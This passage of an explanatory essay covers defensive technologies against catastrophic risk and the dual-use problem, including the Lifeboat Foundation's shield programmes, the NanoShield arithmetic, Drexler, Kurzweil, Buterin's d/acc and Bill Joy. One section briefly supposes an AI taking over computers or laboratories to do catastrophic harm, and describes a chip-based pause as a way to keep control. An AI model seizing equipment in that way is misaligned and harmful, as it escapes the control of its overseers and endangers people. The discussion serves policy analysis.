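# Can defensive technologies reduce catastrophic risk when the same knowledge can be used to attack?

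## Shields, preservers and the dual-use problem

In the study of catastrophic risk, a defensive technology is a tool or system built to prevent a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity, or to limit the deaths if one happens. Examples include vaccines against engineered viruses, software that finds security flaws before intruders do, air filters in public buildings, and underground shelters. Advocates want these defenses ready before the weapons they protect against. But people who prepare against a weapon often have to work out how it would function, and what they learn, and sometimes publish, can help someone else build it.

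There are roughly three views on this problem. Some people would build the defences regardless, because they think the weapons are coming anyway. Others would give up the dangerous research, including work that researchers call defensive. A middle group would build only defences that teach an attacker little, and would restrict what researchers publish about the rest.

### The Lifeboat Foundation and its programmes

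The terms "shield" and "preserver" come from the Lifeboat Foundation, a small nonprofit in Gardnerville, Nevada, that the online-dating entrepreneur Eric Klien founded in 2002. It focuses on existential risks, which it defines, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently reduce its prospects. It describes its shields as programmes to prevent such events and its preservers as programmes to help civilisation survive them. It argues that this work should start early because nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors.

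The foundation opened its first four programmes in August 2006, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). These were BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and eleven more were to follow, among them an AntimatterShield. The list has changed since. The programmes that bear most on deliberate attack, or on recovery from one, are these:

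| Programme | Stated purpose | Effect if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield | Protect against bioweapons and pandemics | Stops a catastrophe |
| NanoShield | Protect against hostile or runaway nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules | Stops a catastrophe |
| InternetShield | Prevent online attacks on hospitals, power utilities and factories, or reduce the damage | Mostly stops a catastrophe |
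| AIShield | Protect against "unfriendly" artificial intelligence | Stops a catastrophe |
| SecurityPreserver | Find attackers before they launch anything | Stops a catastrophe |
| InfoPreserver | Store the skills and knowledge that a society would need to rebuild | Helps survivors |
| LifeShield Bunkers | Shelter people if other programmes fail | Helps survivors |
| Space Habitats | Settle people beyond Earth as a back-up | Helps survivors |

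Shields and preservers differ in function. A shield stops an event before it does its harm, while a preserver helps people, knowledge or institutions come through an event that nobody stopped. The Lifeboat Foundation's programme names do not reliably follow this distinction. SecurityPreserver is a shield by this definition, since it would use surveillance and "sousveillance" (recording by ordinary people instead of the authorities) to identify terrorists before they strike. LifeShield Bunkers is a preserver, which Van Nedervelde, Wang and Wells, who drew up the programme with other advisers to the foundation, call a fallback in case BioShield and NanoShield fail. ParticleAcceleratorShield, an entry on an older list of the foundation's, covers both preventing an accident and living through it. InfoPreserver is clearly a preserver. The foundation suggests that a local store of basic skills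 could shorten the main part of a recovery from perhaps 200 years to 20.

The catalogue also mixes natural threats with threats from people. AsteroidShield, GammaRayShield and SunShield concern natural events, and a better list of known asteroids gives nobody a weapon. BioShield, NanoShield and InternetShield are meant to stop people who can read what the defenders write and adapt. The dual-use problem applies mainly to this second group.

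It is doubtful how much of this exists. By 2011 the foundation had raised a little over $500,000 and spent most of it on conferences and papers. That December, the journalist Ashlee Vance wrote in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that it was unclear how far along any of the projects was. The foundation later raised more in cryptocurrency. The news site Protos traced its bitcoin addresses in *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* (2021) and valued the coins they had received at about $1.9 million at the time of deposit. The foundation itself claimed to have raised $16 million in cryptocurrency. In a later article, *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, Protos found no public proof of development on the shields. Both articles report that the US tax authority revoked the foundation's charitable status in 2020 because it had stopped filing returns.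 However, a charity listing, Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, shows a tax exemption with a ruling date of August 2024, which would fit a reinstatement.

At the end of 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $25,000. Its BioShield proposal alone calls for a $100 billion programme. The activities it listed for donors were mostly books, a website, a blog and support for conferences, and they included no shield or preserver project. The foundation therefore provides no evidence on whether shields work. It is still useful for its vocabulary and for its clear statement of an argument that should be tested on better cases.

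### Knowledge that serves both sides

Dual-use knowledge can serve both a beneficial purpose, here defence, and a harmful one, and the term does not imply which use will prevail. For example, the maker of a widely used program can use a report of an unrepaired flaw to fix it, but an intruder can use the same report to break in. Vaccine makers can learn of a threat from a study of how a virus might escape an existing vaccine, but a hostile laboratory can also learn from it that escape is possible.

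An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The term covers accurate findings, not rumour or propaganda. The hazard depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. A page that is harmless among people without a laboratory may be dangerous among people who have one, so two researchers can agree that a result is dual-use and still disagree about whether to publish it.

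The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain the attack. If one person with modest means can do harm that takes a national programme to prevent, the balance favours offence. New knowledge can shift the balance in either direction, or make both sides more capable without shifting it.

### The argument in four steps

The case for building shields runs as follows.

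1. The dangerous technology will come anyway, whatever the defenders decide.
2. Defenders can build something that stops it.
3. The knowledge they need for this helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
4. So they should build it.

The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* asserts that slowing dangerous technology is "usually not feasible" and concludes that the foundation should speed up defences against every possible threat. The abstract of the foundation's talk *Save Humanity* repeats this reasoning almost word for word and adds space colonies and bunkers as a back-up.

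The foundation makes several exceptions, which the word "usually" allows. It supports relinquishment, a decision not to develop a technology or not to pursue or publish certain knowledge, wherever feasible. It objected when the US government put the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, and it backs a proposal by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil for a law against posting sensitive data on virulent genomes on government websites. It also supports the American programme that helped the former Soviet Union dispose of weapons. These positions are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of step 1, because a law to withhold a genome is worthwhile only if people have some control over when an attacker learns it.

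Timing is another weak point. The same *FAQ* expected that molecular manufacturing, the building of complete products molecule by molecule, might be possible by 2020 or sooner, but it was not. A technology that is inevitable in the long run can still arrive decades later than forecast, and a defender who studies the weapon in the meantime may be the first to find out how to make it. The tone of such forecasts drew criticism in the foundation's first years. In the Foresight Institute note *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, Patrick Salsbury, an associate of that nanotechnology group, called the material alarmist and quoted a line in which the foundation declared "gray goo", self-copying machines that consume the living world, inevitable.

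Step 2 is a claim about engineering, and its strength varies with the threat. Van Nedervelde and his co-authors think that stronger buildings, protected hospitals and similar measures could cut deaths from nuclear explosions and other disasters by a factor of 10 to 50 without very advanced technology, and by a factor of more than 1,000 with better materials. These figures are targets, not test results, but the threat is at least known. For weapons that nobody has built, a defender must guess what to defend against. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down a seat on the foundation's scientific advisory board partly for this reason. In *Missing the boat*, he distrusts predictions about specific future technologies, considers the grey-goo risk small, and doubts that anyone can say with confidence what would protect against such unlikely events. His objection applies to step 2 even if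 some dangerous technology is on its way.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which the foundation's writers hardly defend and in places come close to denying. Van Nedervelde and his colleagues concede that the technology behind their best shelters "will also boost offense", because the small factories that would make strong materials could also make nuclear weapons. They conclude that people will need the better shelters all the more, but those shelters depend on the same technology that increases the threat. The *FAQ* admits that NanoShield, an automated defence against hostile nanomachines, could become an instrument of oppression for its owners, or turn destructive through a software bug or a hacker. The finished shield could therefore be dangerous, as well as the knowledge behind it.

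The foundation's cost figures also suggest that offence has the advantage. It estimates that a nanotechnological attack would need about the same resources as the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which it notes the FBI attributed to one person, whereas it calls for a hundred billion dollars for defence against viruses alone. The two figures concern different weapons, so they can't be compared exactly.

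Maurer's *BioShield* quotes Kurzweil's view that the tools and knowledge for making an engineered pathogen are already more widespread than those for making an atomic weapon. Kurzweil means this as a warning. But if he is right, attackers can already get much of what they need, so each further publication helps them less and defensive research adds less risk than it seems to. Whether step 3 holds therefore depends on what attackers already know and what they lack, and the answer may differ between a virus, a computer flaw and a bomb.

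Step 4 also involves two separate decisions, whether to build a defence and whether to publish the research behind it. The foundation itself treats them separately when it asks for faster work on antiviral medicine and for less genome data on the web. A defender who keeps the research secret is less likely to help attackers but gives up the help of outside colleagues, and the research could still be stolen.

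### Adding up the risk

A simple calculation makes the conflict between steps 2 and 3 easier to handle. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real danger.

Expected catastrophic attacks = attempts × chance that an attempt gains the capability × chance that the defence fails

Suppose that 100 groups or individuals attempt a catastrophic attack in a decade, that each has a 0.01 chance of acquiring a working weapon, and that the defence fails half the time against such a weapon. The average number of catastrophes per decade is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, or one every twenty years. Now suppose that defensive research improves the protection, but its published findings double each attacker's chance of acquiring the weapon.

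| Case | Attempts | Chance of gaining the capability | Chance that the defence fails | Expected attacks per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Research with a strong defence | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Research with a moderate defence | 100 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the research improved the defence, which fails in 35 cases out of 100 instead of 50, yet the world is more dangerous. If research doubles the attacker's chance, the defence must fail less than half as often as before to make anyone safer, which here means a failure rate below 0.25. If research triples that chance, the defence must fail less than a third as often. In general, the defence's failure rate must fall by a larger factor than the attacker's chance rises, which is step 3 expressed in arithmetic.

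The programmes act on different parts of the calculation. SecurityPreserver would reduce the number of attempts that make progress. BioShield and NanoShield would lower the chance that the defence fails, while relinquishment and limits on publication lower the chance that attackers gain the capability. Bunkers and space habitats reduce only what an attack destroys. The calculation treats these parts as independent, but in practice they may affect one another. A strong defence might deter some attackers, and a well-known paper might give others the idea.

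The calculation so far assumes that attackers would never have learned what the research revealed if it hadn't been done. Dropping that assumption, as Step 1 does, can reverse the answer. Suppose attackers would have had the same knowledge two years later anyway, and spread the 100 attempts evenly over the decade. Without the research, the first two years contribute 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 expected attacks. The other eight, with attackers better informed and the old defence still in place, contribute 80 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.8. The total is 0.9, compared with 0.7 with the research and the moderate defence, so the project that looked harmful against a baseline of 0.5 now looks worthwhile. This is because publication adds attack risk for only two years, while the better defence works for the whole decade.

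However, Step 1 can mislead if people apply it only to the attackers. If somebody else would also have built the same defence two years later, the research brings forward both the protection and the danger by two years. The total is then 0.7 with the research and 0.66 without it, so the research does slight harm. Delay can also make the research harmful. If the findings appear at once but the defence takes seven years to build, and nobody else would have built it, the total is 0.91, slightly worse than the 0.9 from doing nothing.

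A published estimate about real viruses has the same structure. The interviewee in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* reasons that nature probably holds at least 100 times as many viruses able to cause a pandemic as ever get the chance to. Identifying one of them and perfectly preventing it from reaching people would therefore avert an expected hundredth of a pandemic. But if identifying it creates a 1 per cent chance each year that someone assembles and releases it, the expected harm over a century is one pandemic, 100 times the benefit. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the comparison depends on it.

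Step 1 also affects this estimate. If attackers would have learned of the virus from another source two years later, the first discovery adds two years of risk, or 0.02 expected pandemics, and the expected harm falls from a hundred times the benefit to twice the benefit. If that other source would also have let health authorities prevent the natural outbreak, the benefit shrinks in the same proportion and the ratio of harm to benefit returns to a hundred.

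## The case for building defences because technology cannot be stopped

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for shields long before the Lifeboat Foundation existed. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", hypothetical machines for molecular manufacturing that could also build copies of themselves. He expected them to transform medicine and industry, but warned that a self-copying machine able to live off the natural environment might spread faster than anyone could respond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, calls this danger "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. It quotes one of Drexler's examples, in which artificial plants no more efficient than 1980s solar cells crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage.

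### Drexler's active shields

Drexler doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. Scientists who abstained on principle would leave the work to others, and a country that banned it would let its rivals take the lead. A worldwide treaty would need inspectors, but the research could go on in small laboratories and would produce nothing as easy to detect as a nuclear test. He also thought assemblers would come at the end of many small steps, each of which would be worth taking for the better drugs, materials or computers it produced. A ban would therefore have to cover a large part of science.

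Drexler's alternative was the active shield, an automated defence that finds and disables dangerous self-replicating machines. He modelled it on the white blood cells of the immune system and called it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Unlike white blood cells, a shield would face opponents who could study it and design around it. He therefore wanted developers to improve prototype shields by playing both sides of an arms race in the laboratory until they knew how much defence was enough to win reliably.

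But whoever plays the attacker's side in that laboratory has to design weapons. As a precaution, Drexler proposed making the laboratory a tiny sealed chamber that would let out information but no machines, and would destroy its contents if anyone tried to open it. That guards against accidents but not against the theft of a weapon design, because the design is information.

Drexler proposed regulation as well as shields. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book on nanotechnology, credits *Engines of Creation* with a plan to separate experimental devices from approved products. Regulators would inspect each new device, and special-purpose manufacturing systems would then make the approved ones cheap and abundant. Most people could get what they wanted without breaking a safety rule. The plan assumes that somebody can control what the machines build,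 at least for law-abiding users, so Drexler doubted suppression but thought some restrictions could work.

Some readers worried more about the shield than about the threat. In Nanotechnology Now's *The Superswarm Option* (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called Drexler's concept of a shield "seemingly suicidal", though he had found it hard to think of anything better. He described his own proposal as insane in its own way, offered it only for discussion, and thought that settling other worlds was the surest route to survival.

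### Kurzweil's argument against broad bans

In *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged people to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He later made a similar case to the US Congress.

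In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil argued that a government could not simply close down nanotechnology, because it is not a separate field. In his view, any broad attempt to give it up would push the work underground, so society would lose the benefits and face a worse danger. This is partly because honest researchers would obey a ban and stop learning, while people who ignored it would continue. When an attack came, the authorities would have few specialists who understood it.

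Regulation also slows defenders more than attackers. As Kurzweil put it, a bioterrorist does not have to put his innovations through the FDA, the American agency that approves medicines. Kurzweil considered self-replicating biotechnology a more immediate danger than self-replicating nanotechnology, and he wanted defences such as antiviral drugs to get much higher priority.

Kurzweil's evidence that defence can keep up came from computer viruses, which also copy themselves and are also written on purpose. He took "some level of comfort" from society's relative success against them. One objection is that a computer virus rarely kills anyone, and the owner of a ruined computer can restore it from a back-up. Kurzweil answered elsewhere that because computer viruses don't kill, more people are willing to release them and society puts less effort into stopping them. This addresses the difference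 in effort but not the back-ups. Software defenders have learned from thousands of attacks that got through, while people defending against a catastrophe may not survive the first one. Whether software defence has kept up is also disputed.

The argument about secrecy depends on how much a ban would hinder the people who defy it. They would lose colleagues, suppliers, training and published results, and many might fail. In the earlier calculation, open research with a moderate defence gave 0.7 expected attacks per decade, from 100 attempts that each had a 0.02 chance of gaining the capability. Suppose a ban leaves defenders so ignorant that they fail to stop 90 per cent of attacks. If it also cuts each attacker's chance to 0.005, the total is 100 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the ban has made people safer. If it only halves the attacker's chance, to 0.01, the total is 0.9 and Kurzweil is right.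 With these invented numbers, the ban has to cut the attacker's chance by more than about 60 per cent to reduce the expected number of attacks.

The futurist Jamais Cascio shares Kurzweil's view of bans but does not believe that technology is inevitable. In *Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he writes that efforts to control powerful technologies have repeatedly driven them into the hands of secretive agencies, political movements and global corporations. Yet he denies that technological development is a law of the universe, and he insists that people can choose the future they want.

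### The NanoShield design

The most detailed design for a shield of Drexler's kind is the Lifeboat Foundation's NanoShield proposal, which Michael Vassar and Robert Freitas wrote in 2006. The foundation gave Freitas its Guardian Award that year, and also gave the award to Bill Joy. The proposal, as published on the foundation's website, opens by ranking biological weapons and emerging diseases, rather than nanotechnology, as probably the most immediate threat to life on Earth.

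The defence must first find the replicators, which are microscopic and could be anywhere in the soil, the water or the lower air. Vassar and Freitas reject the most thorough method, inspecting every particle, because there are too many. They estimate about 10^17 pieces of matter in a cubic metre and about 10^15 cubic metres to search, which makes about 10^32 pieces. The first figure implies pieces roughly two thousandths of a millimetre across, about the size of a bacterium. The second is the volume of a layer two metres deep over the whole surface of the Earth.

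Suppose one tiny inspector could check a thousand pieces every second. Checking everything once a day would take about 10^24 inspectors, each able to tell a dangerous machine from a bacterium or a grain of clay. Even daily checks might be too slow, because a replicator that doubles every hour would become nearly 17 million between inspections.

The proposal therefore relies on detecting heat. A machine that breaks down living matter and rebuilds it as copies of itself uses a lot of energy, some of which escapes as heat that sensors can detect from a distance. Freitas had worked out the physics in a 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. He estimated that an outbreak slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere, while faster replicators would run hotter and could be detected sooner. He concluded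 that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he had examined early enough for a response.

The first layer of that response would be defensive machines, on the same scale as the replicators, that hunt them down. Behind these would be much larger systems, including laser platforms in orbit and curtains of "utility fog", which are swarms of tiny robots that could lock together into a barrier. None of this is close to being built. When the Lifeboat Foundation opened a fund for the programme, its spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said the foundation would not be paying for the curtains or the lasers in the near future (*Launch of NanoShield Fund*, 2008).

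### How a fixed number of defenders could stop exponential growth

Replicators multiply exponentially, so it might seem that the defenders must multiply too, and at least as fast. A world full of self-copying defenders would be dangerous in its own right. The proposal claims that a constant concentration of defenders is enough, and a short equation shows why:

dN/dt = (r − kC)N

Here N is the number of replicators, r is the rate at which they multiply, and C is the concentration of defenders, in number per cubic metre. The constant k is the volume that one defender can search and clear in an hour, so kC is the chance per hour that a given replicator meets a defender and is destroyed. This chance does not depend on how many other replicators there are, so doubling their number doubles both the rate at which they produce copies and the rate at which defenders destroy them.

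The solution is N(t) = N₀e^((r − kC)t), where N₀ is the outbreak's initial size. If kC is greater than r, the exponent is negative and the outbreak shrinks, whatever its size. If kC is smaller than r, it still grows, but more slowly than it would without defenders.

If replicators double every hour, r is about 0.69 per hour. With enough defenders to make kC twice r, or about 1.39 per hour, the outbreak halves every hour, and after twenty hours a million replicators are down to about one. If kC is only half of r, the defenders slow the outbreak but don't stop it, and it doubles every two hours instead of every hour.

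The number of defenders needed depends on how much volume each can search. If one clears a cubic millimetre an hour, the break-even concentration is about 7 × 10^8 defenders per cubic metre. Maintaining that throughout the 10^15 cubic metres would take about 7 × 10^23 machines, which is nearly the army of inspectors that the proposal rules out. Maintaining it within a single cubic kilometre would take about 7 × 10^17. The heat sensors therefore matter too, because they show where to send the defenders. The words "whatever its size" are also important, because an outbreak warm enough for the sensors to notice has already grown.

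The result fails if a replicator and a defender destroy each other, or if each defender can act only once, because the concentration of defenders, C, then falls during the fight. If each defender can disable one replicator, no reinforcements arrive, and C starts at twice the break-even concentration, the equations show that the defence wins only if the outbreak begins with fewer than about 15 replicators for every 100 defenders in the same volume. Against a larger outbreak, the defenders reduce the number of replicators at first, but C then drops below break-even and the surviving replicators multiply faster than the remaining defenders can disable them. Late detection can therefore lose the fight, because the outbreak may already have grown past the threshold.

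It also fails if some of the replicators are out of reach. If each replicator spends half its time where defenders cannot search, the defence needs twice the concentration for the same effect. If a few stay permanently out of reach, they keep multiplying at the full rate r, and no concentration is high enough. The constants r and k depend on the designs of both the replicators and the shield. The attacker may choose a design after the defender does, and an attacker who knows the shield's design can aim to keep replicators out of its reach.

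Vassar and Freitas concede that weapons that do not copy themselves are harder to stop. A replicator gives off heat as it multiplies, and defenders have time to respond before it can do catastrophic harm. An attacker can build non-replicating weapons in a factory, in any quantity, and store them safely until the attack. They arrive at full strength, so even a shield that destroys half of them every half hour may be too slow.

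### Whether the threat is possible

Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could live off the natural environment. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown tiny self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop factories could do the same work better. He blamed a misreading of the first edition for the popular image of "gray goo". If he is right about the factories, a shield built to stop replicators is more likely to face non-replicating weapons, which it handles badly.

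It is unclear whether even the factories would work. Drexler describes a 2006 review by the American National Research Council, which concluded that properties such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted a lack of consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, and was highly uncertain whether faster progress would do more good than harm.

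Freitas had preliminary evidence that the replicators might be unable to sustain an outbreak outdoors, because diamond mechanosynthesis, the placing of single atoms to build diamond structures, might be too unreliable at ordinary outdoor temperatures. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the first goal of its NanoShield Fund was to pay for his study of the question, the Thermal Censorship of Ecophagy Study, which had a budget of $30,000 over two years. The foundation's study plan explains that the useful applications would still be possible if the study confirmed this. A nanofactory could cool the small spaces where it placed its first atoms and assemble the larger parts at room temperature, and medical robots that did no mechanosynthesis on board would work normally inside the body.

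The evidence is preliminary and concerns diamond, so it would not rule out a replicator made of something else. But it is a good reason to do this kind of research before building a shield. A finding that natural limits already prevent the threat would save the cost of the shield and give an attacker only a reason to give up. The evidence also weakens the claim that dangerous technology is sure to arrive, because some of the technologies on the list may never work.

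### What the proposal reveals to attackers

Vassar and Freitas's first answer to the dual-use problem is that defenders will far outnumber attackers. If thousands of honest engineers and a handful of malicious ones read the same design, the honest ones should find and repair most of the weaknesses.

Outnumbering attackers helps defenders less than this suggests, because they must close almost every gap to stop an attacker who needs only one. If a shield has 100 weaknesses and the defenders repair 99, an attacker who discovers five of the 100 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the one still open. If 20 such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

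Their second answer is that the builders would publish some defences, so that outsiders could test them, and keep others secret, so that an attacker could never be sure he had prepared for everything. Military planners and banks do much the same. As with any secret research, outsiders cannot help improve the hidden defences, and the public has to trust that they are defences at all.

The proposal itself withholds little. It publicly discusses ways a replicator might avoid detection, because readers cannot judge a detection system without knowing how it might fail. Nobody can build the replicators, so the disclosure has probably done no harm so far. But if somebody learns to build them, the document will already be in circulation, and nobody will be able to recall it.

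### Who controls the shield

A working shield would monitor the whole planet and could destroy equipment anywhere on it. Its owners could disable a rival's weapons and then attack without fear of retaliation. The foundation's *FAQ* acknowledges two dangers, oppression by the owners and malfunction. Vassar and Freitas call the first, deliberate abuse, the greater. The introduction to *The stealth threat*, an interview with Drexler in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly warns that inventions that help to fight terrorism may become "the tiny engines that rule our lives".

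Their remedy is shared control, so that no single government or group could use the shield alone. How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose five controllers share the shield and decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse it, and a 10 per cent chance of being absent or refusing to act when a real attack comes. These numbers are again invented.

| Who must agree before the shield acts | Chance that the controllers could abuse it | Chance that it fails to act in an emergency |
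|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The best evidence for shared control is that the middle rule does well on both counts, but this depends on the controllers being independent. If all five belong to one alliance and would act together, the chance of abuse returns to 10 per cent under every rule. Independence is also hardest to keep when every controller stands to gain at the expense of people outside the arrangement, which is the case those people fear most.

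Speed is another problem for shared control, because an outbreak that doubles every hour does not leave a day for debate. The shield would have to respond automatically, which would give power to the people who write and maintain its software. The controllers would share only the right to change the rules. Adding controllers also makes a leak more likely, because more people know the secret part of the defence. Finally, whoever finishes the first working shield controls it alone until they agree to share it, and nobody can make them do so at that point.

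One way around this is to build several independent shields instead of one. They could check one another, but they could also misidentify one another as threats. The Foresight Institute has moved in that direction with a later book chapter, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, subtitled "Multipolar Active Shields".

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, designs his programme around this worry about control. He introduced the term "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several things, chiefly defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" comes from differential technology development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies and slowing risk-increasing ones so that protection arrives first. The name is also a reply to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism,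 a movement that wants faster progress of nearly every kind.

Buterin sorts the defences he wants into four groups:

- **Physical defence** means mainly infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains and not from blast or radiation, so he favours tools that let people live without long supply lines.
- **Biological defence** includes air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that a local facility could make within a month.
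- **Cyber defence** covers secure operating systems, protected chips inside phones, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.
- **Information defence** helps people to judge what is true or to spot a scam. His examples are prediction markets and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows the notes which users of opposing political views both rate as helpful.

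He has paid for some of this himself, using a windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to finance Balvi, a fund for work against Covid and other airborne diseases. Balvi requires every project it supports to be open source.

Unlike NanoShield, many of these defences, such as food stores and air filters, protect people without anyone having to design a weapon first. Buterin says the tools for local self-sufficiency carry a low risk of being useful for offence. He admits that other technologies are harder to label, and that one technology may favour different sides at different times. But the open-source rule applies to vaccines as well as filters, and a vaccine project may produce findings that would help an attacker. The two essays offer little guidance on how to handle such findings.

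Buterin rejects central control partly because the central authority may itself cause the disaster. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) cites the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic, and says the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid is unproven, so the first example is weaker than the second. He also complains that too many plans to save the world consist of giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His example in 2023 was the board of the AI company OpenAI, where a handful of people tried to remove the chief executive, would not explain why, and had to back down when the staff threatened to leave.

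Buterin also makes a political argument for defensive technology, which is that free societies survive more easily where defence is easy. The Swiss could give most power to their cantons partly because mountains protected them, while people on the open Eurasian steppe lived under constant threat of conquest. If households and cities own their defences, such as secure software and clean air, a society should have less need of surveillance, censorship or compulsory lockdowns. A central shield, by contrast, protects people by watching them.

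The historical comparison is loose, since mountains have also sheltered warlords, but the claim about technology is easier to test. It holds better for threats that households can counter with equipment they own, such as filters, than for threats that require orbiting lasers.

Buterin's view on whether technology can be stopped is close to Drexler's and Kurzweil's. He argues that delay does enormous harm, because technology and growth have done so much good, and that in a world without a totalitarian government, whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, and names the control of nuclear weapons as a success so far, but he does not believe it can work forever.

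His optimism about defence is weakest for threats that might not allow a second attempt, such as an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence. He observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next one solves it, as with smog and the ozone layer, and he stresses that this happened only because people worked for it. But in both cases they had decades to notice and repair the damage.

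Buterin treats AI as an exception because he sees it as a new kind of mind that may overtake human beings, and he thinks it could cause extinction where most other disasters would leave survivors. He expects somebody to build a superintelligent system eventually unless a world government can find every small group with a few processors, and he does not want such a government. In small Twitter polls he ran, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly in all nine cases, whether a company, a government or an international body would hold the monopoly. In the long term, he hopes for tools that join human and machine thinking more and more closely, so that people stay in charge.

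Critics in AI safety replied that this would take too long. They argued that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, somebody must slow down the bad technologies as well as speed up the good ones. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and in January 2025 he set out the restrictions he would accept if the risk were high and superintelligence could be as little as five years away.

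He first proposes making users, and the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, legally liable for the damage it causes. More unusually, he would also make the owners of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic harm with it. Owners of computers and biological laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure them, and would fund defence without a central plan. He prefers liability to detailed safety rules because such rules go out of date. For example, a failed California bill, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. However, liability does not apply to armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

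If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support creating the ability to impose a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover all of these chips or none, so the signatories could not exempt a favoured army or company. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices.

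Like NanoShield, this scheme relies on shared control, but it gives the controllers a safer kind of power. The three bodies could only let all the chips run or stop them all, whereas NanoShield's controllers could attack things. But since all three must sign, any one of them can halt the industry by refusing. If each had a 1 per cent chance in any week of withholding its signature by mistake or for its own ends, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be about 79 per cent. The scheme also has to be built into the chips before the emergency, so governments must agree on it while the danger is still in dispute.

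Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so a pause is only worth having if people use it to build defences. Yet the proposal implies that people can sometimes hold a technology back for a year or two, and that the time would be valuable. A pause might work for advanced AI because it depends on large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can find. The small laboratories in Drexler's argument against a treaty would be much harder to locate.

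## The case for giving up dangerous research, and whether research can be halted

Buterin would accept a temporary pause. Bill Joy, whose essay Kurzweil was answering, wanted people to leave some things undiscovered. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published the essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in April 2000. Markoff (2000) noted in a news report on the essay that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, but Joy was one of the computer industry's leading engineers.

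### Joy's argument

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs processed uranium or plutonium and a large plant to make it, which few groups can afford and inspectors have some chance of finding. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), the text of a talk he gave before the essay appeared, Joy called this the great advantage people had in controlling twentieth-century weapons. He expected the new technologies to be small, portable and within reach of small groups. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, in a passage quoted at length in Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000). Anyone who has that knowledge can copy it, whereas uranium has to be mined.

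Joy also worried about self-replication. An attacker who wants to destroy a hundred cities with bombs needs about a hundred bombs, but a contagious disease needs to start only once, whether deliberately or by accident. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he said he was less concerned about a film villain than about an ordinary business venture that went disastrously wrong.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics that would help verify compliance, but he was vague about who would enforce this. When Markoff interviewed him, Joy doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development, although he expected businesses to do most of the work.

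The claim that knowledge alone is enough was premature in 2000. Joy told Walker that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, but he expected this barrier to fall as more of their work moved onto computers. If practical skill remains hard to acquire, small groups are less dangerous than he feared, so there is less reason to stop research because of them.

### Why Joy distrusted shields

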